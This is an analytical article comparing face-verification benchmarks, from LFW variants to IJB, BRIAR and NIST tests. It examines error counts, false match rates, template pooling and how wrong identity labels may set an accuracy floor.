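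In 2018, Tianyue Zheng and Weihong Deng, who had worked on CALFW, released Cross-Pose LFW (CPLFW), another test set of people from LFW. The user marcelohaps counts 11,648 images of 3,929 people, all but 21 of whom have at least two pictures, in *CPLFW HF-ready*, a copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Far fewer people have a second picture in LFW, so CPLFW must include many new photographs. According to *Cross-Quality LFW* (Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll, 2021), the two people in each impostor pair have the same sex and race, as in CALFW.

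### Look-alikes

Similar-Looking LFW (SLLFW) keeps LFW's genuine pairs but replaces its impostor pairs with 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people, which crowd workers picked from LFW's pictures. *Fine-grained face verification* (2017) introduced the set under the name FGLFW and considers an impostor who deliberately seeks out somebody he resembles. In a controlled survey, people scored 99.85% on LFW but 92.03% on SLLFW, and the software of the time scored 10 to 20 points lower.

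Better networks have since recovered nearly all of that loss. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *MLFW*, measured 99.82% on LFW and 99.68% on SLLFW for a network called SFace, or 11 errors against 19. A weaker network in the same comparison made 30 errors on LFW and 120 on SLLFW, so look-alikes still cause many more errors in some software.

### Blurred pictures and drawn masks

LFW's photographs are too uniform to make a good test of image quality. To measure this, Knoche and colleagues gave every picture a quality score

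Q = (1 − B + S) / 2.

B is BRISQUE, which measures visible distortion, and S is SER-FIQ, which measures how stable a network's embedding of the face is. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most LFW pictures score between 0.7 and 0.9, and the two pictures in a pair differ by only 0.056 on average.

Knoche and colleagues built two test sets with larger differences in image quality. For XQLFW*, they chose pairs of original LFW pictures whose quality scores differ by at least 0.15. For XQLFW, they first blurred some of the pictures and shrank them by factors from 3 to 16, then chose pairs in the same way. In both sets, pairs showing two different people had to match in sex and race.

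| Network | LFW | XQLFW* (untouched pictures) | XQLFW (some degraded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 99.13% | 74.22% |
| MagFace | 99.63% | 99.35% | 76.95% |
| FaceTransformer | 99.70% | 99.35% | 87.90% |
| ST-M1, trained to cope with low resolution | 97.30% | 96.50% | 90.97% |

ArcFace made 30 errors on LFW, 52 on the untouched pairs and about 1,547 once the set included degraded pictures. ST-M1 made the fewest errors on the degraded set but 162 on LFW, over five times as many as ArcFace, so LFW results alone would not have identified the best network for blurred pictures.

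During the COVID-19 pandemic, Wang and colleagues added masks to CALFW's pictures to make Masked LFW, or MLFW. Their program cuts a mask template into patches, fits each patch to the face, adjusts the brightness and softens the edge. In half of the 6,000 pairs, only one face wears a mask. In the other half, both faces do, and Wang and colleagues deliberately gave genuine pairs different masks and impostor pairs the same mask, so software that relies on the mask tends to give the wrong answer. This arrangement lowered the networks' accuracy by at least two points more than random masks did.

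SFace made 562 errors on MLFW and 250 on the same pairs without masks, so the masks did not cause all of the MLFW errors.

### Fifteen networks on five sets

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because developers train and test their networks differently. In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained 15 ResNet100 networks on one platform and tested them all on the same sets. They paired each of five training methods (ArcFace, CurricularFace, MagFace, AdaFace and UniFace) with each of three collections of web pictures (MS1MV2, WebFace4M and Glint360K), using each method's default settings.

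The methods differ in how they penalize the network during training. ArcFace, for example, uses a fixed margin between the angles of different people's embeddings, while AdaFace varies the margin with image quality.

| Test set | Mean accuracy | Errors per 6,000 pairs | Lowest and highest accuracy | People in the pairs | Most uses of one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.79% | 13 | 99.73–99.82% | 4,281 | 12 |
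| CFP-FP | 98.91% | 65 | 98.29–99.23% | 500 | 24 |
| AgeDB-30 | 98.05% | 117 | 97.60–98.40% | 388 | 28 |
| CALFW | 96.09% | 235 | 95.97–96.18% | 2,996 | 11 |
| CPLFW | 94.04% | 358 | 92.92–94.98% | 2,296 | 13 |

The published CFP-FP scores are multiples of 1/7,000, so that set probably has 7,000 pairs. Its figure of 65 errors is then a rate, not a count. CFP-FP and AgeDB-30 use some pictures more than 20 times, so one bad photograph could cause a noticeable share of their errors.

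Between LFW and CPLFW, accuracy falls by less than six points, but the number of errors rises about 28-fold, from 13 to 358. Accuracy changes little because CPLFW has only 345 fewer correct answers than the nearly 6,000 on LFW. Someone relying on these decisions would still notice the difference, since about one in 480 is wrong on LFW and one in 17 on CPLFW.

Averaging over the sets also hides this. The mean accuracy over all five is 97.4%, but CPLFW and CALFW account for three quarters of the errors and LFW for less than 2%, so a higher mean mostly reflects better results on CPLFW and CALFW.

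Even the lower scores overstate how accurate a working system would usually be, because the protocol fits a separate threshold to each test set, such as LFW or CPLFW. A working system usually has to use one threshold for front views, profiles and old photographs, so it would make more errors on at least some of them.

The choice of training pictures affected the number of errors on CPLFW more than the training method did. The five networks trained on MS1MV2 averaged 413 errors, and the five trained on Glint360K averaged 319. The averages for the five methods were all between 353 and 367. Kim and colleagues count about three times as many pictures and four times as many people in Glint360K as in MS1MV2. On LFW, each of the 15 networks made between 11 and 16 errors, too few to show the benefit of the extra data.

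On CALFW, by contrast, all 15 networks made between 229 and 242 errors, whatever their training data, and the best of the six networks that Wang and colleagues tested in 2021 had already made only 242. Because the 15 networks differ so much on CPLFW, their similar error counts on CALFW are unlikely to be a coincidence. They may all be getting roughly the same 200 pairs wrong, either because the pictures are too difficult or because the names are wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some people in CALFW may have the wrong name. If wrong names are the reason, CALFW is already saturated at about 96% accuracy.

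The comparison with AgeDB-30 also suggests that something besides age contributes to the errors on CALFW. Every pair in AgeDB-30 has a gap of 30 years, nearly twice CALFW's estimated average, but the networks make half as many errors on it. Its makers collected the pictures by hand and labelled them from captions. They don't describe matching strangers by sex or race, and a lack of such matching may also make the test easier.

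### Why CPLFW is harder than CFP-FP

CFP-FP and CPLFW both test pose, but the networks make more than five times as many errors on CPLFW. Larger pose differences are unlikely to explain this, because every CFP-FP pair combines a front view with a profile, which is already close to the largest difference possible.

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that cuts each face into small patches and compares every patch in one picture with every patch in the other. In LFW's genuine pairs, 46.2% of patches find their best match in the same position in the other picture. The share is lower when a head turns, because the eyes and nose move within the frame. It is 23.6% in CPLFW and 20.3% in CFP-FP, so pose seems to displace the features at least as much in CFP-FP, the easier set. Blur and wrong identity labels would also scramble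 the matches, and CPLFW's share might be higher without them.

Networks trained on WebFace4M made 44% fewer errors on CFP-FP than networks trained on MS1MV2, but only 18% fewer on CPLFW. This also suggests that CPLFW's errors do not come mainly from the kind of pose difference in CFP-FP, since one would otherwise expect the two reductions to be closer.

Wrong names could explain part of the gap. Many of the people in LFW were only briefly in the news, and a web search for an obscure name can turn up somebody else. The best score on CPLFW in Ozturk and colleagues' comparison is 95.40%, or 276 errors, so roughly 276 labels at most are wrong. That many wrong labels could account for most of the gap, but it would mean that about 9% of the genuine pairs were wrong, compared with seven in 3,000 on LFW, which seems high for such a widely used set.

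The evidence that poor image quality is responsible is weaker. The two pictures in a CPLFW pair differ in quality by 0.078 on average, only a little more than in LFW, and Knoche and colleagues attribute the increase to SER-FIQ's sensitivity to turned heads. The untouched pairs in XQLFW* differ by 0.177, yet ArcFace makes only 22 extra errors on them. But these figures measure the difference in quality between two pictures, so they would not reveal pairs in which both are poor.

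The choice of impostors probably matters, but only in combination with pose. XQLFW* also pairs strangers of the same sex and race, and SLLFW pairs look-alikes, yet strong networks make only about 20 to 50 errors on these sets. Similar strangers evidently don't cause hundreds of errors when most faces are near-frontal. Turning the head lowers the scores of genuine pairs, so the threshold that gives the fewest errors is lower too, and more strangers of the same sex and race can reach it. If CFP-FP's makers paired strangers more loosely, a low threshold would cause fewer errors there.

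Models may also score higher on CFP-FP because they saw some of its faces in training. Kim and colleagues point out that test and training sets both come from the public web, and CFP-FP's 500 celebrities seem more likely to appear in a training set than the minor news figures in CPLFW.

Researchers could test most of these explanations without new photographs. They could check whether the names are correct in the CPLFW pairs that every network gets wrong, and re-pair the different people in CFP-FP so that both people in each pair have the same sex and race. Until someone does this, the 358 errors on CPLFW are a poor estimate of how much pose reduces accuracy.

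### Natural and edited pictures

CPLFW, CALFW, SLLFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB-30 contain real photographs, altered only by cropping and alignment. A low score on one of these sets is therefore good evidence that a network has trouble with some real photographs. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the makers often changed several things at once. CALFW, for example, differs from LFW in its age gaps, photographs and impostor pairs. The error rate also isn't an estimate for everyday pictures, since CALFW's makers, for instance, picked the photographs of each person that were furthest apart in age.

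Editing gives researchers more control. MLFW and CALFW have the same underlying pairs, so the drawn masks must have caused the 312 extra errors SFace made on MLFW. XQLFW allows a slightly less controlled comparison, because its pairs differ from those in LFW and XQLFW*.

The weakness of edited sets is that their makers decide how much to degrade the images. Faces in LFW are about 112 pixels wide. Shrinking one by a factor of 3 leaves about 37 pixels, and a factor of 16 leaves 7. A milder range of factors would have given ArcFace a better score than 74.22%. Knoche and colleagues cite research showing that real low-resolution pictures differ from ones shrunk by software. They used randomly shaped blur to get closer to real pictures, though the results may still differ. XQLFW can show that heavy blur reduces accuracy far more in some networks than in others, but its scores can't predict how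 often a system will fail with a particular distant camera.

Transferable Adversarial LFW contains LFW pictures altered to fool face recognition networks. SFace scored 64.47% on it, which measures the model's resistance to attack, not its accuracy in poor light or on turned heads.

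## Tests at strict false match rates and on distant or low-resolution faces

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and the datasets modelled on it have too few impostor pairs to show whether a system lets through one stranger in 10,000 or one in a million, a difference that matters to a bank. Users of larger benchmarks therefore fix the false match rate (FMR), usually at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and report the true accept rate (TAR) at that rate instead of balanced accuracy.

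### What millions of impostor pairs make measurable

BLUFR's 47 million impostor comparisons come from re-pairing LFW's photographs. Most developers now use two newer collections, IJB-B and IJB-C, whose pictures are also harder to match. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of pairs in each. The last three columns are calculated from those counts.

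| Test | Genuine pairs | Impostor pairs | Accepted at FMR 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, standard protocol | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| IJB-B | 10,270 | 8,000,000 | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| IJB-C | 19,557 | 15,638,932 | 1,564 | 156 | 16 |

Plain accuracy would be useless on these sets. IJB-C has about 800 impostor pairs for every genuine one, so a program that rejected every pair would be right 99.9% of the time.

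At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the table shows 80 or more impostor pairs above the threshold, which is enough for a fairly stable result. At 1 in 1,000,000, the threshold on IJB-B depends on eight pairs, so a few wrong labels could move it. The number of genuine pairs also limits precision. With 19,557 of them, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 3% has a margin of error of about ±0.24 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because the same people appear in several pairs.

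The stricter tests show differences between systems that score the same on LFW. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) proposes a training method called DQM-Face and compares it with earlier methods using the same training pictures. ArcFace, MagFace, QMagFace and DQM-Face all score 99.83% on LFW, or 10 errors each. On IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the FNMR is 7.31% for ArcFace, 5.92% for MagFace, 5.73% for QMagFace and 5.17% for DQM-Face. DQM-Face thus rejects 29% fewer genuine pairs than ArcFace.

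### The Janus benchmarks

IJB stands for IARPA Janus Benchmark. Janus was a programme on unconstrained face recognition run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. People marked the faces in IJB-A, the first of the series, by hand, so it covers the full range of head poses, including profiles. LFW contains only faces found by an automatic detector tuned to frontal views. *The MegaFace Benchmark*, by Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, reports that IJB-A has 25,813 pictures of 500 people.

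IJB-A's successors are larger. IJB-B has 21,798 still images and 55,026 video frames of 1,845 people. IJB-C has 31,334 still images and 117,542 video frames, and Kim and colleagues report that it includes 3,531 people.

These tests rarely compare one picture with one other picture. They compare templates, and here the word has a different meaning from NIST's, where a template is the embedding of a face. A Janus template is a set of stills or video frames of one person, which the software has to combine into a single embedding. If the pictures have embeddings z₁ to zₙ, the usual way to pool them is an average,

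template = (w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where every weight w is 1 in the simplest version. Kim and colleagues point out that plain averaging gives a blurred frame as much influence as a sharp one, and much of the later research tries to choose better weights.

Failures to find or align a face also count, so *Learning to Attract and Repel* describes IJB-B and IJB-C results as system-level figures.

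### A million strangers

In 2015, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues at the University of Washington released MegaFace, which greatly increased the number of impostors. They started from 100 million Flickr photographs that Yahoo had published. They cycled through about 500,000 user accounts, taking one photograph from each per round, and assumed that two faces in the same photograph belonged to different people. This gave them 1,027,060 faces of at least 690,572 people. The test uses these people as "distractors", strangers whom the software must not report as a match.

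The faces to be recognized came from other collections, including a set of 80 celebrities with 50 photographs each. Comparing those 4,000 photographs with every distractor gives about 4 billion impostor pairs, so even at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, about 4,000 pairs score above the threshold.

The best-known result is for identification rather than verification. Algorithms that ranked the right person first in more than 95% of searches among 10 distractors did so in only 35% to 75% of searches among a million. The photographs of the people being searched for were the same, so the added distractors caused the whole drop. Differences in head pose also reduced accuracy more in the larger gallery.

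MegaFace was less demanding in other ways. Its makers removed blurry faces and kept only those larger than 50 by 50 pixels, though about 197,000 of the faces are turned more than 40 degrees to the side. Each impostor pair is a celebrity and a random person from Flickr, not matched by sex or age.

The university no longer distributes the photographs. Papers on new training methods now mostly report IJB-B and IJB-C.

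### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

The table gives FNMRs, converted from the TARs in the papers. The last two rows come from *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues, 2026), which compares ArcFace with its own method, Q-Margin. Both were trained in the same way on WebFace42M, a set of 42 million web pictures of 2 million people.

| Network | Source | Training set | IJB-B, 1 in 10,000 | IJB-B, 1 in 100,000 | IJB-C, 1 in 10,000 | IJB-C, 1 in 100,000 |
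|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Sony and colleagues | WebFace4M | 6.09% | 10.99% | 4.94% | 9.42% |
| AdaFace | Sony and colleagues | WebFace12M | 5.59% | 12.50% | 4.62% | 11.39% |
| DQM-Face | *Learning to Attract and Repel* | MS1MV2 | 4.62% | 8.65% | 3.42% | 5.17% |
| ArcFace | Koutsianos and colleagues | WebFace42M | 3.91% | 7.74% | 2.46% | 4.30% |
| Q-Margin | Koutsianos and colleagues | WebFace42M | 3.56% | 6.33% | 2.22% | 3.65% |

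Even Q-Margin rejects one genuine pair in 27 on IJB-C at the stricter setting, and one in 16 on IJB-B. The best result that Koutsianos and colleagues quote from elsewhere is from TopoFR, which uses a network about twice as deep and has an FNMR on IJB-C of 1.99% at 1 in 10,000 and 2.90% at the stricter setting. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) describes networks small enough for phones, one of which has an FNMR of 4.01% on IJB-C and 5.49% on IJB-B at 1 in 10,000. That is no worse than some of the full-sized networks in the table.

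Results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Sony and colleagues measured an FNMR of 4.62% for AdaFace trained on WebFace12M, while Kim and colleagues list 2.34% for the same method, training set, benchmark and FMR. Sony and colleagues worked from faces that were already tightly cropped, and the cropping or the pooling may account for the difference. The difference is larger than most improvements from new training methods.

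The comparison between ArcFace and Q-Margin is cleaner. Koutsianos and colleagues trained one version of Q-Margin three times from different random starting points, and the results varied by less than a tenth of a point, far less than the gap to ArcFace. But they chose the best of 13 Q-Margin settings based on results on IJB-B and IJB-C rather than on separate data, so the figures in the last row probably overstate its accuracy slightly.

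Adding training pictures reduces errors, but by less each time. Kim and colleagues list results for one method, PartialFC, using networks of the same size trained on 4, 12 and 42 million pictures. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on IJB-C, the FNMR fell from 2.78% to 2.42% to 2.18%, so about ten times as many pictures removed about a fifth of the errors.

The ranking of models can reverse at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, the level at which NIST reports results for border photographs. In Sony and colleagues' tests on IJB-C, AdaFace does slightly better than ArcFace at 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in 1,000,000 it rejects 26.83% of genuine pairs, compared with 16.95% for ArcFace. The threshold at this stricter rate depends on only about 16 impostor pairs. When Sony and colleagues combined AdaFace's scores with those of BLIP2, a general model for images and text that is much worse at recognizing faces,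 the combination rejected 14.19% of genuine pairs at the same FMR. The most likely explanation is that AdaFace gives a handful of impostor pairs very high scores and BLIP2 doesn't, so the combined scores allow a lower threshold.

### Why several pictures are better than one

A small invented example shows what pooling does. Suppose that a good portrait of someone has the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and that four poor video frames of the same person give

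(1, 2, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 2).

Suppose a portrait is represented by the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and four frames of the same person by (1, 2, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 2). The 1 represents the person's identity, and the 2 is an error due to blur, shadow or an odd angle, which points in a different direction in each frame. The cosine between any one frame and the portrait is 1/√5, or 0.45. Averaging the four frames gives (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps the identity part but reduces the length of the error from 2 to 1, because the errors partly cancel. The cosine rises to 1/√2, or 0.71. With a threshold of 0.65, the system would reject each frame on its own but accept their average.

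For n frames with unrelated errors of length e, the cosine is

1 / √(1 + e²/n).

With e = 2, pooling sixteen frames would raise the genuine score to 0.89. Pooling raises some strangers' scores too. A look-alike whose portrait has a cosine of 0.3 with this person's would score 0.13 against a single frame and 0.21 against the four pooled frames. But the gap between the genuine score and the look-alike's would grow from 0.31 to 0.49, leaving more room to set a threshold between them.

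Averaging doesn't help if the frames share the same error, as frames taken a fraction of a second apart often do. Four frames of a head turned the same way might all give (1, 2, 0, 0, 0), and their average would still score 0.45.

A useless frame can also lower the average's score. If the fourth frame is replaced with one that shows mostly hair and has the embedding (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), the average scores 0.60, and the system rejects the person. Leaving that frame out gives 0.655, just enough to pass.

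Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, try to find such frames automatically. They train a copy of the recognition network to predict how similar a picture's embedding will be to that person's average embedding, and by how much this exceeds its similarity to the nearest other person's average. They weight each picture by the first prediction and drop it if the second isn't above zero.

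On IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, weighting alone cut the FNMR from 8.32% to 5.53% for a network trained on surveillance footage, but only from 4.36% to 4.22% for one trained on web pictures.

A system that compares one live photograph with one stored portrait, as a simple passport check does, can't average out errors because it has only one embedding on each side. It will probably make more errors than you would predict from a Janus score on pictures of the same quality. Letting the person try again doesn't replace averaging, since each new attempt also gives an impostor another chance. A camera that records video could pool its frames if the person moves enough for the errors to differ.

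### Small faces and surveillance video

In most IJB-B and IJB-C pictures, a person is the intended subject, but in surveillance footage the face may be incidental. TinyFace has 169,403 pictures of 5,139 people, cropped from crowded scenes, and Kim and colleagues report an average size of 20 by 16 pixels. A face in LFW is more than five times as wide.

TinyFace results measure identification rather than verification, as the share of searches in which the right person ranks first. Narayan and Patel (2026) report 76.18% in *FaceMoE*, while the best figure in Kim and colleagues' 2025 survey was 75.80%. In 18% of searches, the right person is not among the first ten candidates, and these cases make up most of the failures.

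IJB-S has surveillance videos of 202 people, filmed at a US Defense Department site from various distances and heights. Developers use it for several tasks, and results differ so much between them that an accuracy figure for IJB-S means little unless the task is stated.

| Task on IJB-S | Type of measure | Result | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance video against good stills | Identification: right person ranked first | 73.04% | KP-RPE, in Kim and colleagues |
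| Surveillance video against surveillance video | Identification: right person ranked first | 44.81% | FaceMoE |
| Surveillance video against surveillance video | Identification: right person found, with false alarms in 1% of searches for absent people | 14.85% | FaceMoE |
| Good still against good still | Verification: TAR at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 92.45% | ArcFace, in Sony and colleagues |

Only the last row can be converted to an FNMR, and it involves no surveillance footage. The FNMR is 7.55% and rises only to 9.71% when the FMR becomes 100 times stricter. On IJB-C, the same network's FNMR rises from 4.94% to 16.95%. About 7% of the genuine still pairs in IJB-S apparently score too low for any reasonable threshold to accept, perhaps because of bad crops or wrong labels.

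The first two rows suggest how much one good picture improves accuracy. When both sides of the comparison are surveillance video, the best software ranks the right person first less than half the time, from a set of only about 200 people.

That small gallery makes identification look more accurate than it would be in use. Kim and colleagues added 10,000 other people to the 202 in the IJB-S gallery and searched it again with the same surveillance videos. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 62.0% to 48.4%.

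### Faces at up to a kilometre

BRIAR is a later IARPA programme on recognizing people from long distances and high viewpoints. IARPA lists counterterrorism, the protection of transport sites and border security among the programme's intended uses. Lars Ericson, then its manager, told AFCEA, a defence-technology association, that researchers and users outside government seldom deal with such distances and viewpoints.

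Oak Ridge National Laboratory gathered the BRIAR data from people who agreed to take part, unlike the people in web collections. *Expanding Accurate Person Recognition to New Altitudes and Ranges* (2023) describes the first two collections, which had over 350,000 stills and 1,300 hours of video of about 1,000 people. The cameras included ordinary Nikons, commercial surveillance cameras, special long-range equipment and drones. By the fifth collection, according to *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), distances reached 1,000 metres and viewing angles reached 50 degrees from above. Some of the tests use clips in which the face is visible, and others limit facial information so that software has to rely on body shape and gait.

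Unlike TinyFace, BRIAR has a verification test in common use. In the version that Narayan and Patel follow, called Protocol 3.1, the software compares 5,435 video clips of 260 people with controlled pictures of 615 people. FaceMoE, which they had trained further on BRIAR footage, has these results:

| FMR | TAR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 81.27% | 18.73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61.47% | 38.53% |
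| 1 in 10,000 | 42.36% | 57.64% |

At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, more than half of the genuine clips fail to match. A similar network without the extra training has an FNMR of 66.23%. By contrast, every FNMR on IJB-C at this FMR is below 5% in the table of 2025 and 2026 results above.

Tu and colleagues report far lower error rates under the same protocol, though apparently for an easier task. Their published rates are consistent with counts out of 260 people, so they seem to have pooled all of a person's footage into one template. If their filter rejects every picture of a person, there is no template to compare. For the network trained on web pictures, the rates after filtering are consistent with counts out of 249 people, which suggests that 11 dropped out. The table counts those 11 as rejected, as NIST would.

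| Network | Pooling | FNMR at 1 in 1,000 | FNMR at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, trained on web pictures | Plain average | 57.3% | 80.8% |
| ArcFace, trained on web pictures | Weighted | 37.3% | 56.9% |
| ArcFace, trained on web pictures | Filtered and weighted | 16.5% | 28.1% |
| CosFace, trained on BRIAR footage | Plain average | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| CosFace, trained on BRIAR footage | Filtered and weighted | 1.2% | 7.3% |

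Software can recognize most people at these distances if it has the right training data and a lot of footage, but it fails on most of them with web training and plain averaging. Better pooling of the same footage removed well over half of the web-trained network's errors at both settings, even after counting the people it newly failed to recognize.

The paper's headline result is at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, where the web-trained network's TAR rises from 8.5% to 59.8%. If each person has one pooled template, comparing 260 templates with a gallery of 615 people gives only about 160,000 impostor pairs. That is too few to measure such a low FMR, so the results at 1 in 1,000 deserve more weight, although 1.2% there is only three of the 260 people.

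### Where little of the face is left

Tu and colleagues also tested their method on raw video from two sets of security cameras. The median face was 33 pixels high in the first set and 16 in the second. In this identification test, the system, which combined face and body recognition, was given video of a person and had to find them in the other cameras' footage. The right person came first in 79.7% of searches in the first set and 60.8% in the second.

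Faces contributed very little to that. Tu and colleagues also scored the whole ranked list from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning more of the correct matches are near the top. Adding the face to the body raised the score from 62.58 to 62.97 in the first set and from 26.28 to 26.37 in the second. Some of the people were partly hidden or facing away, so low resolution isn't the only reason faces added so little.

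Tu and colleagues also included cases in which detection had failed, and found that the software could compare only 77% of the true matches in the first set and 80% in the second. Filtering out poor frames lowered those shares to 71% and 72%, because it left some stretches of video with no frames. In the first set, the filter made the ranked list worse overall, although the frames it kept were better. A test that excluded such cases would overrate the filter, because it would ignore the true matches lost through filtering.

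## The same algorithms on controlled and uncontrolled images in NIST's tests

Results on the Janus and BRIAR benchmarks can't show how much accuracy a given algorithm loses when the photographs get worse, because research teams train their networks and crop faces in different ways and seldom test on posed portraits. NIST's one-to-one evaluation gives the most direct evidence of that loss. NIST runs each developer's sealed software on several hidden collections, from visa portraits to pictures taken by unattended kiosks. Because the software stays the same, any difference in its error rate between collections must come from the photographs, their labels or the way NIST paired them. Because the collections are hidden, developers can't tune their software to the test pairs, as they can with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

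Good portraits taken under controlled conditions were already fairly easy to verify before neural networks became the dominant method. In NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) of 2006 and Multiple Biometrics Evaluation (MBE) of 2010, the best software rejected about 1% of genuine pairs or fewer at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000.

The current evaluation began in February 2017, and NIST lets each developer submit a new algorithm every four months. The evaluation was part of FRVT until 2023, when NIST split that programme in two. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, tests of identity verification are now part of FRTE (Face Recognition Technology Evaluation), and tests of image analysis, such as quality checks, are part of FATE.

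### The collections

The table draws on 2020 descriptions by Grother and colleagues and on a summary by the vendor Neurotechnology. NIST gives only orders of magnitude for the number of images.

| Collection | Images | People | Rule for pairing strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa portraits | About 100,000 | All ages, from more than 100 countries | None |
| Application portraits | About 1 million | Adults from more than 100 countries | Same sex |
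| Mugshots | About 1 million | US adults | Same sex |
| Border webcam pictures | About 1 million | Travellers from more than 100 countries | Same sex |
| Wild pictures | About 100,000 | Adults, many in press photographs | None |

The kiosk pictures came later. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* notes that they include a higher share of very low-quality images than the border collection does.

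Despite its name, NIST's "visa–border" test compares border pictures with the application portraits NIST added in 2019, not with the older visa collection. The application portraits all come directly from a camera, whereas many of the visa images are photographs of paper prints.

The wild and mugshot tests each have about a million genuine pairs, but the visa test has only about 10,000. A false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.03% on visa portraits therefore means about three rejected pairs.

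### Visa portraits against press photographs

The most detailed results that include the wild collection date from March 2020, when Grother and colleagues published error rates for 207 algorithms. NIST reported visa and wild results at the same FMR, 1 in 10,000, and paired strangers without regard to sex or age in both, so these results are easier to compare than mugshot and wild results, which NIST reported at different FMRs.

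| Algorithm | Visa, FNMR at 1 in 10,000 | Wild, FNMR at 1 in 10,000 | Mugshot, FNMR at 1 in 100,000 | Wild images it failed to enrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yitu 003 | 0.03% | 3.25% | 0.66% | 0.00% |
| SenseTime 003 | 0.05% | 3.29% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| VisionLabs 008 | 0.07% | 2.82% | 0.31% | 0.09% |
| Paravision 004 | 0.12% | 2.88% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| Neurotechnology 008 | 0.23% | 3.01% | 0.76% | 0.18% |
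| Hikvision 001 | 0.36% | 2.71% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong 001 | 0.07% | 14.92% | 0.31% | 12.78% |
| Veridas 003 | 1.54% | 2.99% | 7.34% | 0.06% |
| Digital Barriers 002 | 9.68% | 4.36% | 8.77% | 0.71% |
| Median of all algorithms | 0.61% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The median algorithm rejected about six times as many genuine pairs on wild pictures as on visa portraits. The ratio was over 100 for Yitu and about 8 for Hikvision, but these ratios reflect the visa results more than the wild ones. The first six algorithms in the table each rejected between 2.3 and 3.3 percentage points more of the genuine pairs on wild pictures.

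At equal FMRs, Veridas made about twice as many errors on wild pictures as on visa portraits. Its result on wild pictures looks better than its result on mugshots, but the mugshot result was measured at an FMR ten times stricter and against strangers of the same sex.

Digital Barriers' algorithm and a few other weak ones made more errors on visa portraits than on wild pictures at the same false match rate (FMR). Their developers may have trained them mainly on web photographs of adults, which would make them less accurate on children and on photographs of prints. Controlled capture helps most when the algorithm has been trained on similar people and similar images.

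NIST's hardest collection in 2020 came from investigations of child exploitation. Even the best result, from Paravision, rejected 24.67% of genuine pairs at the very lenient FMR of 1 in 100. The software couldn't encode 5.7% of those images, compared with 0.08% of the in-the-wild images. Some of this difficulty comes from the subjects' ages, which range from infancy to adolescence.

### A floor just under 3%

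The 50 best algorithms on the wild images all had FNMRs between 2.71% and 2.99%, although they came from many different developers. On visa portraits at the same FMR, the 50 best ranged from 0.03% to 0.32%, a tenfold difference.

The algorithms also ranked differently on the two kinds of image. Hikvision was first on wild pictures but 63rd on mugshots, and SenseTime was first on mugshots but 81st on wild pictures. The wild test probably wasn't measuring skill at hard photographs, because if it were, the strongest algorithms on other tests should have done at least fairly well on it. The good algorithms all seem to have failed on much the same 2.7% of wild pairs, and small differences decided their order.

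Later results support this. The table shows the best FNMR in each test. The 2020 figures come from Grother and colleagues' report, and those for March 2023 and October 2026 come from Neurotechnology's summaries of NIST's results.

| Test | FMR | March 2020 | March 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa against visa | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.26% | 0.06% | No longer reported |
| Visa against border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.42% | 0.16% | 0.14% |
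| Mugshot against mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.27% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| Wild against wild | 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100,000 | 2.71% | 2.93% | No longer reported |

Between 2020 and 2023, the best error rates fell by more than three quarters on visa portraits and by more than half on visa–border pairs. The best error rate on wild images hardly changed, even allowing for the stricter FMR in 2023. Neurotechnology's algorithms followed the same pattern, with FNMR falling from 0.76% to 0.23% on mugshots but only from 3.01% to 3.00% on wild images, again at a stricter FMR in 2023.

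In March 2023, the company's software rejected 13 times as many genuine pairs on wild pictures as on mugshots, at the same FMR of 1 in 100,000. Pose is unlikely to explain the difference, even though many of the wild pictures show turned heads. In a version of NIST's visa–border test where the two head angles differed by at least 45 degrees to the side, the best software rejected only 0.31% of genuine pairs, at an FMR ten times stricter than in the wild test. Ageing is an unlikely explanation too, because the best FNMR on mugshots taken 12 or more years apart was 0.19%.

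That leaves covered faces, very small faces, extreme combinations of problems, and wrong names. Wrong names could account for all of it. A pair labelled genuine is wrong if either picture has the wrong name, so if about 1.4% of the images were mislabelled, about 2.7% of the pairs labelled genuine would show two different people. Good algorithms would all fail to match those pairs, so they would get nearly the same score.

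I don't think anyone can tell from the published error rates how much of the floor is due to labels.

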